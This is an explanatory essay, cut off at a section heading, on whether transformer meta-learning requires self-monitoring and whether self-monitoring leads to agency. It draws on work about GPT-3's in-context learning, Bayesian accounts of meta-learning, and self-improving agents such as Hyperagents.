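# Does learning to learn require self-monitoring, and does self-monitoring lead to agency in transformer models?

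## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Since about 2020, larger models have also been able to pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, and AI safety researchers have debated what else might come with that ability as models grow. One argument is that a model that learns how to learn must keep track of its own thinking (self-monitoring), and that a system that does so either is already an agent or will become one.

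The claim appeared in compact form in a 2023 comment on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a fictional dialogue about language models posted on LessWrong, a web forum where AI safety is often discussed. Another reader had asked why anyone should expect text predictors to become agents, when predicting text does not require agency. The commenter replied that the most common reasons people give for expecting later, more powerful models to be agentic cluster around two sentences: "Meta-learning requires metacognition. Metacognition is, requires, or scales to agency." The commenter added that some people start from generalisation or high performance instead of meta-learning, and that some may have a kind of reasoning other than metacognition in mind. They also disagree about whether scaled-up transformers can become powerful in this way. The commenter gives no names or numbers and does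 not argue for the reasoning, so the comment is evidence only that some people reason this way.

### Transformers and their training

The transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It has a stack of layers, and in each one a mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position draw on the tokens before it, so any earlier token can affect the prediction. The network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, determine what it computes. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights and 96 layers.

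Training sets the weights in stages. During pre-training, an algorithm runs the network over a large body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjusts the weights to make those tokens more probable. Formally, it lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | tokens so far). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. It may answer a question or produce more questions, because the training text also contains lists of questions.

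Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. Developers train the model further on example conversations and with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task and the algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. Post-training can reward completing a task, whereas pre-training rewards only prediction. If the finished model monitors itself or pursues goals, researchers have to do further work to find out which stage is responsible.

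### Meta-learning

Ordinary machine learning trains a network on one task. Meta-learning trains it on many tasks, so the trained network learns a new one quickly. Meta-learning has two loops. The outer loop is the training run, which changes the weights slowly over all the tasks. In the inner loop, the trained network improves at a particular task within a few examples.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, applied this vocabulary to a language model. The outer loop is pre-training, and the inner loop is in-context learning, which happens while the model processes a single input and does not change its weights. For example, a prompt might contain several English sentences with their French translations, followed by an English sentence alone, and the model continues the text with the missing translation. GPT-3's input could typically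 fit 10 to 100 such examples. The training data was ordinary text, not a set of lessons. Such text sometimes repeats the same small task within a passage, and a network that picks up the pattern predicts the rest of the passage better.

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, and found that across 42 benchmarks, performance rose faster with size when the models were given several examples than when they were given none. They suggested that larger models may be more proficient meta-learners. This result is a large part of why people think scaling up transformers leads to anything beyond better text prediction.

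The result surprised many people because GPT's designers had not built it to meta-learn. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay responding to GPT-3, attributed the ability to the size and variety of the training, and quoted the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick on a similar discovery in his own field: "it's something that just happens." Botvinick's conditions for this were a system with memory, reinforcement learning that shapes how the memory is used, and a series of related tasks. GPT-3 met the first condition and, loosely, the third, but its training involved no reinforcement learning.

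Brown and colleagues used "meta-learning" to mean the two-loop structure and little else. They left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from scratch when it reads the examples or recognises a task from its training. This difference matters for the question of self-monitoring. Recognising that a prompt calls for French means selecting a skill the weights already hold, and it is harder to see why that would require a system to monitor itself than why learning from scratch would.

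*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains that the inner loop, the learning procedure inside the trained network, can differ from the outer loop that trained it in its learning rate, way of updating and built-in biases. The outer loop measures and corrects errors, which looks a little like self-monitoring, but the algorithm that does this is outside the model. If meta-learning requires self-monitoring, that self-monitoring must therefore happen in the inner loop.

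The inner loop can itself improve. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), GPT-3 worked through a series of regression problems within one prompt, predicting numbers from earlier examples. On single problems, it matched or slightly beat Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method. It also did better on the last problem than on the first. This is learning to learn in quite a literal sense, with the weights fixed throughout. The paper explains the improvement only by GPT-3 adjusting its prior expectations about the problems to fit the kind it was getting.

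### Metacognition

The psychologist John Flavell brought the word "metacognition" into use in the 1970s to mean people's knowledge of their own cognitive processes and their active monitoring and regulation of those processes. For example, a child monitors and regulates her learning when she notices that she doesn't yet know a list by heart and goes over it again.

Most later work starts from the form that Nelson and Narens (1990) gave the idea in *Metamemory*. They divide cognition into an object level, which does the remembering or problem-solving, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. In monitoring, information flows up from the object level and changes the meta-level's model. Control runs downward, with the meta-level starting, continuing, stopping or changing an activity at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone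 handset and control to speaking into it.

Their main illustration is a student preparing for an exam. The student first decides how well to learn the material. While studying, the student judges how well they have learned each item, compares that judgement with the target, then carries on, tries another method or moves to the next item. The judgement can be badly wrong. In one of Nelson's experiments, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they later recalled 49%. The *Metacognition* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes some such errors to people treating ease of processing as a sign that they are right, which often works but often fails in hurried reasoning. Inaccurate self-monitoring still counts as self-monitoring, so a model's overconfidence alone does not show that it has none.

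Metacognition requires more than an exchange of information between two parts of a system. The meta-level has a model of the object level, which has no model of the meta-level in return. Nelson and Narens contrast this with two department chairmen who discuss their respective departments, where neither is above the other. By the same reasoning, a transformer does not have metacognition merely because its layers pass information along. Some part of the network has to carry information about how another part is doing. A forecasting program that gives a 60% chance of rain expresses first-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the world. It would be monitoring itself if it also registered that its forecasts tend to be wrong in this kind of weather. Distinguishing first-order uncertainty from self-monitoring inside a neural network requires tests designed for that purpose.

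Monitoring and control can also occur separately. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no influence on it. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark for language models, includes the opposite case, control without monitoring, in which a system applies the same policy to all its answers whether they are right or wrong. A model that attached the same warning to every reply would be an example. A purely spylike monitor never acts, so people who equate metacognition with agency must mean monitoring and control together.

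Researchers who work on language models often use the word more loosely than this. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no consensus on a definition. Many papers use the term for any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it. Others reserve it for a model's ability to judge its own competence from its internal representations. The loose sense makes the first half of the LessWrong reasoning easy to satisfy but gives little support to the second half, because a program can revise a draft on instruction without registering anything about its own processing.

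### Agency

In a thin sense, a system is an agent if someone can predict its behaviour well by crediting it with a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance and contrasted it with the physical stance, which explains a system by its mechanism. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the contrast into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, by giving the mapping from its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent, by giving the function that it optimises. Bayes' rule then yields the probability of each description from behaviour alone:

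*P*(agent | behaviour) ∝ *P*(behaviour | agent) × *P*(agent)

They illustrate the method with an object moving around a small grid. If it reached the same square from every starting point, going around any obstacles, that would favour describing it as an agent, whereas repeating a fixed sequence of turns would favour describing it as a device.

Very simple systems can pass a test of this kind. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) reports that some theorists class thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others reply that these only behave as if they were agents. Its companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), holds that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and expresses doubt that outward behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. If agency meant no more than passing such a test, there would be nothing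 left for the LessWrong reasoning to prove, because treating a base model as having the goal of continuing text plausibly already predicts much of what it does, at any size and with or without self-monitoring.

People fear or hope that later models will have agency in a fuller sense, meaning that they will choose actions for their expected effects on the world, in pursuit of goals that persist across situations. A thermostat lacks this kind of agency because it switches the heating on without estimating what will follow. A base model writing the lines of an ambitious character also lacks it if the ambition disappears with the next prompt. One participant in the LessWrong thread drew a similar line, counting optimisation as agency only when its target lies outside the optimiser.

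Engineers usually define agency less strictly. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that the conditions for agency in AI are much looser than those researchers apply to humans, but it still treats action towards an objective as central because this distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from habit. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. This definition does not require lasting goals. The book describes an agentic language model as the model plus a "harness", a program that writes the prompts, calls external tools, tracks the state of the task and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person guiding each step.

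The harness complicates any claim about transformers, since it can make a goal persist simply by copying it into each new prompt. The model and harness together may then meet the fuller definition even if the model alone does not.

### Three claims and three verbs

The LessWrong comment contains three claims. The first is that meta-learning requires metacognition. The second is that metacognition is, requires or scales to agency. The third is that scaled-up transformers develop agency, and the commenter found people divided on this one.

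The first claim allows no exceptions, so one system that learns to learn without monitoring and controlling its own processing would refute it. Similar claims in the academic literature are less sweeping. Fields and Glazebrook (2024) titled their paper *Meta-learning goes hand-in-hand with metacognition*, but two things can go hand in hand without either being necessary for the other. Liu and Van Der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that effective self-improvement "requires" an agent to evaluate, reflect on and adapt its own learning processes. But they are discussing agents that go on acquiring new abilities with little supervision, which is far more demanding than picking up a translation task from a prompt, so a reader can accept their thesis and still reject the first claim.

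The second claim is really three claims, and they differ in what they predict.

| Verb | What it asserts | What follows for a meta-learner, given the first claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | Metacognition is itself a form of agency | It is an agent | One system with metacognition and no agency |
| requires | Metacognition cannot occur without agency | It is an agent | One system with metacognition and no agency |
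| scales to | More metacognition tends to bring more agency | It may become an agent | Many systems whose metacognition grows while their agency does not |

On the first two readings, the claim implies that every meta-learner is an agent, because every meta-learner would have metacognition and everything with metacognition would have agency. One clear case of a meta-learner without agency would show that at least one of these two steps is false, though not which one. If self-monitoring requires agency, it also cannot exist first and produce agency later, a consequence that people who use "requires" may not intend. People who picture a model that first learns to monitor itself and later acquires goals are relying on "scales to".

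GPT-3 is an awkward case for the two stronger readings. Its makers described it as a meta-learner, but it is hard to find any goal it had that outlasted a prompt. Someone who wants to keep the first claim with "is" or "requires" must either credit a text predictor from 2020 with agency or deny that its in-context learning was meta-learning of the relevant kind. The second option is open because Brown and colleagues did not decide whether the model was learning tasks from the prompt or recognizing tasks it had learned in training. But anyone who takes that option must define the relevant kind before checking which models are agents, or the claim will be true by definition.

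GPT-3 doesn't refute "scales to", since a tendency allows for exceptions, especially early ones. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, an essay from the same circle of forums, contains a version of this claim. In the essay, agency begins as a minor algorithm that helps a network learn from context, and it gains more influence over the network's decisions during training. The essay also describes agency as "little more than a menagerie of meta-heuristics", which is closer to "is", and many people probably don't separate the two verbs. The weakness of "scales to" is that it doesn't specify how much self-monitoring a model should have before agency appears. Testing it requires comparing many models and accounting for post-training, which could increase both self-monitoring and agency without either causing the other.

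The third claim can be true or false regardless of whether the first two are true. Someone could accept the first two and still think that transformers will never meta-learn well enough, and that agents will come from some other design. Someone could also reject the first two and still expect agents built on transformers, because developers want them. A participant in the 2023 thread held a similar view, doubting that GPT-style methods would lead to agents by themselves but expecting people to create them by other means because it looked very profitable. Developers have since built many agents out of language models, but these agents support the reasoning in the comment only if self-monitoring made them agents.

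## The case that learning to learn requires self-monitoring

The argument starts from what it takes to improve a learner. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a biologist who discovers an insect species, measures three specimens at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and has to guess the length of the next one. If the measurements improve the guess, the biologist has learned something about the species. The biologist would be meta-learning if, after studying many species, they made better use of three specimens, perhaps by working out how far to trust so small a sample.

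Random changes to a learner might occasionally improve it, but to improve it reliably, something has to register how well the learner did on earlier species and change how it learns in response. This looks like metacognition as Nelson and Narens defined it, with learning as the object level. Information about the learner's progress is monitoring, and the change in method is control.

The mathematics has the same structure. Plaat and colleagues, in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write meta-learning as one optimisation inside another, which in simplified notation is:

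θᵢ(ω) = the θ with the lowest loss on the training examples of task *i*, given ω

ω\* = the ω that gives θ₁(ω), θ₂(ω), … the lowest total loss on test examples

Here θ is what the learner sets while learning one task, and ω is whatever governs how it learns, such as its starting point or learning rate. The outer loop (the second line) needs the test losses, which measure how well the learner learned. The premise that meta-learning needs information about learning is therefore close to true by definition. Whether this counts as *self*-monitoring is much less clear, because the definition doesn't specify what takes the measurements.

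### Metaprocessors

In their commentary on the article by Binz and colleagues, Fields and Glazebrook call meta-learning "one function of metacognition". If they are right, everything that meta-learns has metacognition, as the first claim requires. They picture a metaprocessor, a component of a larger cognitive system that takes as input learning algorithms and their outcomes, or equivalently a learner's settings and its test scores. In the insect example, the metaprocessor would receive the information that a learner that gave small samples a lot of weight had scored worse than one that gave them less, but it would never receive a measurement of an insect.

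Their support for this is weak. They cite earlier work on metacognition and point out that both processes use memory and attention, in brain regions that include the default mode network. But two processes can share brain regions without one being part of the other.

Kuchling, Fields and Levin (2022), in *Metacognition as a Consequence of Competing Evolutionary Time Scales*, give a reason to expect metaprocessors in living things. They consider an organism whose inputs change at different speeds, such as a moving object and the scenery behind it. Suppose *n*₁ bits of input change every cycle, with period τ, and *n*₂ bits change more slowly, with period τ₂. Processing one bit takes *m* steps at an energy cost of ε each. An organism that processes everything on every cycle pays (*n*₁ + *n*₂)*m*ε. One that processes the slow bits only when they change pays

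(*n*₁ + (τ/τ₂)*n*₂)*m*ε + Δ

where Δ is the cost of detecting the change and redirecting effort. The second organism spends less if

Δ < (1 − τ/τ₂)*n*₂*m*ε

An organism that processes 100 slow bits only when they change, every tenth cycle, avoids processing 90 bits per cycle on average. It saves energy overall if the switch that detects the changes uses less energy than processing those 90 bits would. Kuchling and colleagues count this switch as a simple metaprocessor. They conclude that, other things being equal, organisms with metacognition will generally come to dominate those without it, because even a small energy saving compounds over generations.

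This proof shows an advantage under a condition on Δ, but not a requirement, because the wasteful organism can still learn. The switch also responds to a change in the world, so it doesn't need information about how well the organism's own processing is going.

It counts as metacognition only because Kuchling and colleagues define the term very broadly, as the regulation of any lower-level computational process. By their definition, a thermostat is a metaprocessor for a furnace's switch, if we treat the thermostat and furnace as a single system. So is any learning algorithm, since it takes a function and some data and returns a changed function. They also find metaprocessing in the bacterium *E. coli*, where a slow chemical process adjusts the sensitivity of the faster one that steers the bacterium. If metacognition is this common, learning to learn does require self-monitoring, but unless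 thermostats are also agents, that gives very little support to the claim that self-monitoring leads to agency.

Narrower definitions make the claim more interesting and harder to establish. According to *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (2014), even the "lean" metacognition that many animals have requires them to represent properties of their own cognitive processes, at least implicitly, and to use these for control. In *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, Watson (2024) defines metacognition as awareness of one's own knowledge and says its evolution in other animals is poorly understood.

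Kuchling and colleagues make one argument that meets a stricter standard. An autonomous system in a complex environment has to select its own training data. It can do this by a fixed rule, but improving the selection requires a higher-level process that has a longer memory and measures learning progress. For example, a student might notice that she learned more from an hour of flashcards than from an hour of rereading, and change her routine. She is monitoring her own learning, and it is hard to see how she could reliably improve her routine without doing so. This seems to be the best version of the claim that learning to learn requires self-monitoring, but it covers only systems that choose what or how to study, and GPT-3 did not choose its training text.

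### The regress

Fields and Glazebrook acknowledge that if a metaprocessor improves the learner, something must also train the metaprocessor. A human researcher can measure test scores and adjust the settings, but in a self-contained system, the lower-level components have to train the metaprocessor using feedback from the environment. This training "cannot, on pain of infinite regress," itself be meta-learning. If every trainer first had to learn how to train, training would never begin. Some relatively inflexible component must start the process, and in their view this makes any layered system less than optimal.

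Engineers run into the same problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, observe that adding a "meta-meta" system to improve the improver only moves the difficulty up a level. They instead put the improver inside the program that it edits. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes another approach, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge. This approach leaves open what judges the evaluators.

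Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to do without a designed improver. They built a network that can rewrite all its own weights, and ran versions of it more often if they earned more reward. Starting from random weights, the network needed about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection to settle on an option that always gave a reward over one that never did. Simple hill climbing, which tries random changes and keeps the best, did equally well. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a cart, the self-modifying network improved faster than hill climbing. This suggests that selection had also favoured good ways of self-modifying.

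In a third experiment, the rewarded option changed at random intervals, and the network adapted only when its inputs included the reward. This supports the premise that a learner needs feedback. But the feedback came from outside the network and showed which option had been rewarded, so the network could use it without registering anything about its own processing. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether selection itself counts as a minimal optimiser. If it does, the regress ends in a rule that gives good performers more running time but has no information about how well the rule itself works.

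Every system that learns to learn might still need a monitor above it, so the regress doesn't refute the first claim. But it shows that the highest monitor cannot have learned to learn, and that this monitor can be as simple as natural selection or the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights. The regress argument also doesn't require this monitor to be inside the system it trains.

In *Meta-learning*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) reply to the commentaries on their article but do not address the link with metacognition or the regress. They mention Fields and Glazebrook only for suggesting that researchers study meta-learning in simpler biological systems. They explain that they use meta-learning as a tool for building models of human learning, and that how people acquire their learning algorithms is outside the article's scope. When meta-learning is used as a tool, the researcher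 sets up the outer loop, so there is no internal metaprocessor to account for. Their silence is therefore weak evidence for either side.

### Systems that improve themselves

The first claim is more plausible for systems that are meant to keep improving with little human help. Liu and Van Der Schaar make the fullest argument of this kind in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025), the position paper that the previous section introduced. They treat learning as the lower-level process and divide the metacognition above it into three components:

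- Metacognitive knowledge is the agent's assessment of its own abilities, of the tasks it faces and of the learning strategies available to it.
- Metacognitive planning is deciding what to learn next and how.
- Metacognitive evaluation is reflecting on how the learning went, in order to learn better later.

A programming agent with all three might detect that it often fails on a certain kind of bug, decide to practise on small test programs, and later check whether its success rate had risen. If it hadn't, the agent would try another way of practising.

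Liu and Van Der Schaar call metacognition intrinsic when the agent itself exercises this control over its learning, and extrinsic when its designers fixed the loop in advance. They find that existing self-improving agents rely mostly on the extrinsic kind. One of their cases is STaR, in which a language model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, a program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the model trains on it. The model has no control over what it practises. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, has more control because its language model proposes the next task based on what the agent can already do, but people still designed the cycle of proposing, attempting, checking and storing skills. In Generative Agents, a simulated town, the characters write general reflections on their memories, but a fixed threshold determines when.

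These examples also count against a strict reading of the requirement. STaR made models better at reasoning even though people had designed the whole loop. The title's claim therefore depends heavily on the word "truly". Liu and Van Der Schaar predict that fixed loops won't carry over to new domains or keep up as agents become more capable. This is a prediction about engineering, and they describe the evidence as preliminary. They also discuss dividing the metacognitive work between people and agents, so even on their account some of it can happen outside the agent.

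The *Hyperagents* experiments bear on this prediction. Zhang and colleagues started with a simple program built around a language model whose weights never change. One part of the program, the task agent, attempts the tasks. Another, the meta agent, reads earlier results and edits the program's code, including its own. The tasks included predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers compared this system with a version whose meta agent could not change, and with two versions of an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which people had written the procedure for proposing improvements. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

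| Improvement procedure | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The program can rewrite it | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Stays as it was at the start | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| People wrote it, for coding tasks | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| People wrote it, then adapted it to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The program that could rewrite its procedure did significantly better than the second and third systems, though the zeros in paper review exaggerate the gap, because the initial program scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. Its advantage over the fourth system was not statistically significant. The improvement procedure evidently has to suit the task, but on these results it matters much less whether the program or its designers adapt it.

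Zhang and colleagues found better evidence that the program learned to learn when they moved evolved programs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They held the meta agent fixed while it produced new task agents, and within 50 rounds the best of these scored 0.630, up from zero. Moving only the evolved meta agent produced a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 from moving only the task agent. Most of what carried over was therefore skill at improving agents.

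Some of that skill looks like self-monitoring. During the earlier runs, the programs had added code to record their scores and calculate trends, and a memory for storing lessons. One entry described a recent change that had over-corrected, so the program was accepting 94% of papers, and the next entry described a fix. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain on the new task partly to this tracking and memory, based on a qualitative reading of what the programs had built. The comparison in the table can't isolate the effect of monitoring, because the unchanging meta agent could also read earlier results. In these experiments, the programs also couldn't control the rules for scoring programs and choosing which to build on.

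A system can get information about its learning from sources other than a score. *SelfSearch* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own implementation without any reward, using records of its earlier attempts at self-improvement. The agent also inspects what its tools return and runs local checks on its changes, so it has plenty of other information about how it is doing.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, think that current models are far from learning autonomously. In their view, a deployed model learns essentially nothing, and developers have outsourced its learning to human experts who choose the data, set the training recipe and watch the results. They propose an architecture with three parts. System A learns from observation, System B learns from action, and System M, the meta-controller, selects which of them operates and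 on what data. System M would use signals such as prediction error and uncertainty to open and close the connections between the other parts. A child does something similar when she realises that she doesn't understand a toy and switches from experimenting with it to asking for help.

This is a direct argument that autonomous learning needs monitoring and control, but so far Dupoux and colleagues offer only a blueprint for such a system. Their proposal also faces the regress. System M would monitor learning by following rules that stay fixed throughout the system's life, so it would not learn how to monitor. An outer, evolution-like process would set those rules by comparing whole simulated lifetimes according to a fitness function written by people. They estimate that this could take millions of lifetimes.

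Dupoux and colleagues' description of current models also creates a problem for the claim that learning to learn requires self-monitoring. They treat prompting as adaptation that the user carries out, so they don't count in-context learning as the model learning. Someone who does count it, and who agrees with them that current systems cannot sense their own performance, has a case of meta-learning without metacognition. A defender of the claim must argue either that in-context learning isn't learning by the model or that current systems can sense their own performance. The second position is reasonable, but it needs evidence from experiments on models, because an argument about what learning requires cannot show what current models can do.

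### Where the outer loop sits

In ordinary meta-training, the outer loop stops when training does. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual test, in which whatever the outer loop adjusted stays fixed and only the inner loop runs. Binz and colleagues train a network on lengths from many insect species. With its weights then fixed, the network takes in a few lengths from a new species and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next length. During training, the training algorithm scores the network's predictions across species and uses the scores to change its weights, so that algorithm has the information about how the learning is going. The trained network receives only the lengths, and its standard deviation expresses first-order uncertainty, because the uncertainty is about insects.

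The same applies to GPT-3. In their reply, Binz and colleagues describe large language models as a special case of meta-learned models, trained with the same objective on roughly the whole internet. By the time a user gives GPT-3 a few translated sentences, pre-training is over and its predictions are no longer scored.

The argument for the first claim therefore depends on an ambiguity. "A system that learns to learn" can mean the training process together with the network, or the network alone. Kuchling and colleagues say of the thermostat example that whether something is a metaprocessor depends on where one draws the boundary of the larger system. If the boundary includes the training algorithm, the system monitors and controls its learning, in a minimal sense. If it includes only the network, the argument gives no reason to expect any monitoring inside. People who expect language models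 to become agents usually have the network in mind, since that is what developers deploy. *AI Training Manager* (2026) describes a separate manager that monitors a training run and makes limited corrections to it, but this clearly doesn't mean that the model being trained has learned to monitor itself.

Fixed weights don't rule out internal self-monitoring. Kirsch and Schmidhuber prove that a large enough network with memory can imitate a network that rewrites its own weights, by storing the changing weights in its memory. A defender of the first claim can therefore reply that the network might have developed an outer loop of its own. But the proof shows only that this could happen, not that learning to learn requires it.

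The best example for the claim that learning to learn requires self-monitoring is GPT-3's improvement over a series of regression problems within one prompt. No training algorithm was running, so whatever made it better at learning must have been inside the model. But the researchers attributed the improvement to a change in GPT-3's expectations, which requires information about the problems but not about its own performance. Similarly, a biologist who has found that most insects in a region are about 10 cm long will make better first guesses about the next species there without reviewing her past guesses. Bayesian accounts of meta-learning offer a similar explanation for in-context learning in general.

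The argument still holds for open-ended self-improvement. A system needs information about its own learning, and has to act on it, if it is to keep finding better ways to learn in domains its designers did not foresee and without people doing the work for it. Even then, some fixed procedure must start the process. The argument does not show that the same is required of every system that learns in context, such as a base model reading examples in a prompt.

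This narrower version also gives less support to the view that self-monitoring leads to agency. Voyager and the *Hyperagents* programs already had tasks and ways to act on them before they began to improve. If agents like these need self-monitoring to keep improving, that is not evidence that self-monitoring would turn a text predictor into an agent.

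## The case that learning to learn requires only prediction

A network can learn to learn just by learning to predict. Suppose a developer trains a network with memory to predict sequences, each from a new source. In theory, the best possible result is a network that predicts like a Bayesian statistician, who starts with a view of which sources are likely and revises it with each observation. The statistician has to keep track of the source, but not of their own thinking. A network that learns this way would be a counterexample to the claim that learning to learn requires self-monitoring.

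### What the training rewards

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the theory. Each round of training begins with a random draw of a source θ, such as a coin with some bias, from a prior distribution *P*(θ). The source then produces a sequence of observations *x*₁, *x*₂, and so on. Before each observation, the network outputs a probability π for every possible value. Over many rounds, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log π(next | past), the same loss as in the pre-training of language models. The network never receives θ, so it can predict well only by inferring what it can about θ from the observations. The lowest possible average loss belongs to the predictor

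π\*(next | past) = Σ *P*(θ | past) × *P*(next | θ, past)

where the sum runs over all the possible sources. Each source implies a prediction, and π\* averages these predictions, giving more weight to sources that fit the past better. Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution.

Binz and colleagues give a short proof that no predictor has a lower expected loss than the Bayesian predictor, π\*. The expected extra loss of any other predictor *q* is the average of log(π\*/*q*), with the observations drawn as in training. That average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is never negative and is zero only when they are the same. So any departure from Bayesian prediction raises the expected loss. Information about the network's own performance lowers the loss only if it brings the predictions closer to π\*.

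The proof describes the best possible network, which training might not produce. Binz and colleagues see little difficulty in representing π\* with a network, since wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function. They know of no theorem that guarantees training will find π\*, but networks trained this way often come close.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Take a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the best prediction that the next flip will be heads is

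*p* = (*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no flips this gives one half. The table compares two cases in which three-quarters of the flips so far were heads.

| Heads so far | Prediction of heads | Prediction after one more head | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 4 | 0.667 | 0.714 | 0.048 |
| 30 in 40 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 0.006 |

The same observation moves the prediction about eight times as far in the first case as in the second. From the outside, this looks like a learner that knows how much it has learned. The algebra can also encourage that impression, because the formula for *p* is equivalent to the rule

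new *p* = old *p* + (*x* − old *p*) / (*n* + 3)

where *x* is 1 for a head and 0 for a tail. Here the learner appears to compare its prediction with the result, work out its error and correct itself, more cautiously each time. But a program can produce exactly the same predictions by keeping two counts, one of heads and one of tails, and never calculating an error. The counts also give its uncertainty about the bias. The standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* + 3)), which falls from 0.18 after the 4 flips to 0.07 after the 40. This is first-order uncertainty, because it is about the coin.

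Similarly, suppose the biologist who measured insects of 16, 12 and 15 cm knows that the average lengths of species vary around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The best guess for the next insect is then 13.8 cm, and the biologist can calculate it using only the number of specimens and their total length.

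Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, a type that carries a memory forward from one step to the next, on sequences of ten coin flips. When plotted, its memory states formed a grid much like the one the theory predicts, with one point for each count of heads and tails. Heads followed by tails led to nearly the same state as tails followed by heads. The network had learned how to learn about coins, and its memory mainly held a tally of flips. A metaprocessor of the kind Fields and Glazebrook describe would also have needed the outcomes of learning, such as test scores.

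In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues extended this to 14 small tasks. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were "bandits", in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. After training, the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayesian optimum on all 14.

The bandit tasks are the more surprising evidence, because doing well on them includes deciding when to gather information. For machines that either pay or don't, the best strategy requires remembering only the wins and losses on each machine. This is true even though an agent may have to try the less familiar machine when the other has paid better so far, which looks like acting on the limits of its own knowledge.

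Mikulik and colleagues also examined the networks' memory states. They learned a mapping from these states to those of the Bayesian program, and another in the opposite direction, then checked whether the mapped states led to the same outputs. The Bayesian program could reproduce the networks' outputs well, but the networks could not always reproduce the program's. The researchers suspect that the networks stored more than they needed, for example by distinguishing heads-tails-heads from tails-heads-heads. That extra information would still be about flips. But the memory wasn't just a tally, so these experiments can't rule out that it held traces of something else, although the networks did not need anything else to perform as they did.

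### Transformers on artificial sources

A transformer has no memory state of this kind, but it can look back over everything in its input. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested whether small transformers, with at most 26 million weights, also approach Bayesian prediction. They trained one transformer on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with any bias, then tested both on the same flips of 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, so training on only two biases helped the transformer almost exactly as much as the narrower prior helped the Bayesian predictor.

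Harder sources needed larger models. In one, each token stood for a pair of hidden symbols that changed independently, and the code linking tokens to pairs was different in every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the best possible predictor's loss was 0.038 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the source. For two-layer transformers, the gap was about 0.14 bits, slightly larger than for a Bayesian predictor that ignores the hidden pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training reduced it to 0.040 bits.

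In two further tests, a learner that monitored its own errors might have had an advantage. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sources that stayed the same throughout a sequence, then tested them on sequences in which the source changed after 256 tokens, without any signal. A Bayesian predictor built for unchanging sources keeps pooling old observations with new ones, so its loss rises suddenly after the change and falls slowly. The transformers' losses did the same. In the other test, the researchers scrambled the token labels, so an assumption that had held throughout training became false. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's loss was still 2.309 bits per prediction, compared with 2.299 for the Bayesian predictor, which could not drop the assumption either.

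A learner with a running record of its own errors could have detected the jump and given less weight to the old observations. These transformers apparently either kept no such record or didn't use it, but their training data contained no changes, so nothing in training would have taught them to look for one. Training on sources that sometimes change would probably produce a transformer that recovers faster. But the Bayesian predictor for such sources would too, because it estimates the probability that the source has changed, which is also first-order uncertainty. Feder and Urbanke caution that similar losses don't show that the transformers compute what a Bayesian predictor computes.

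### Gradient descent inside the network

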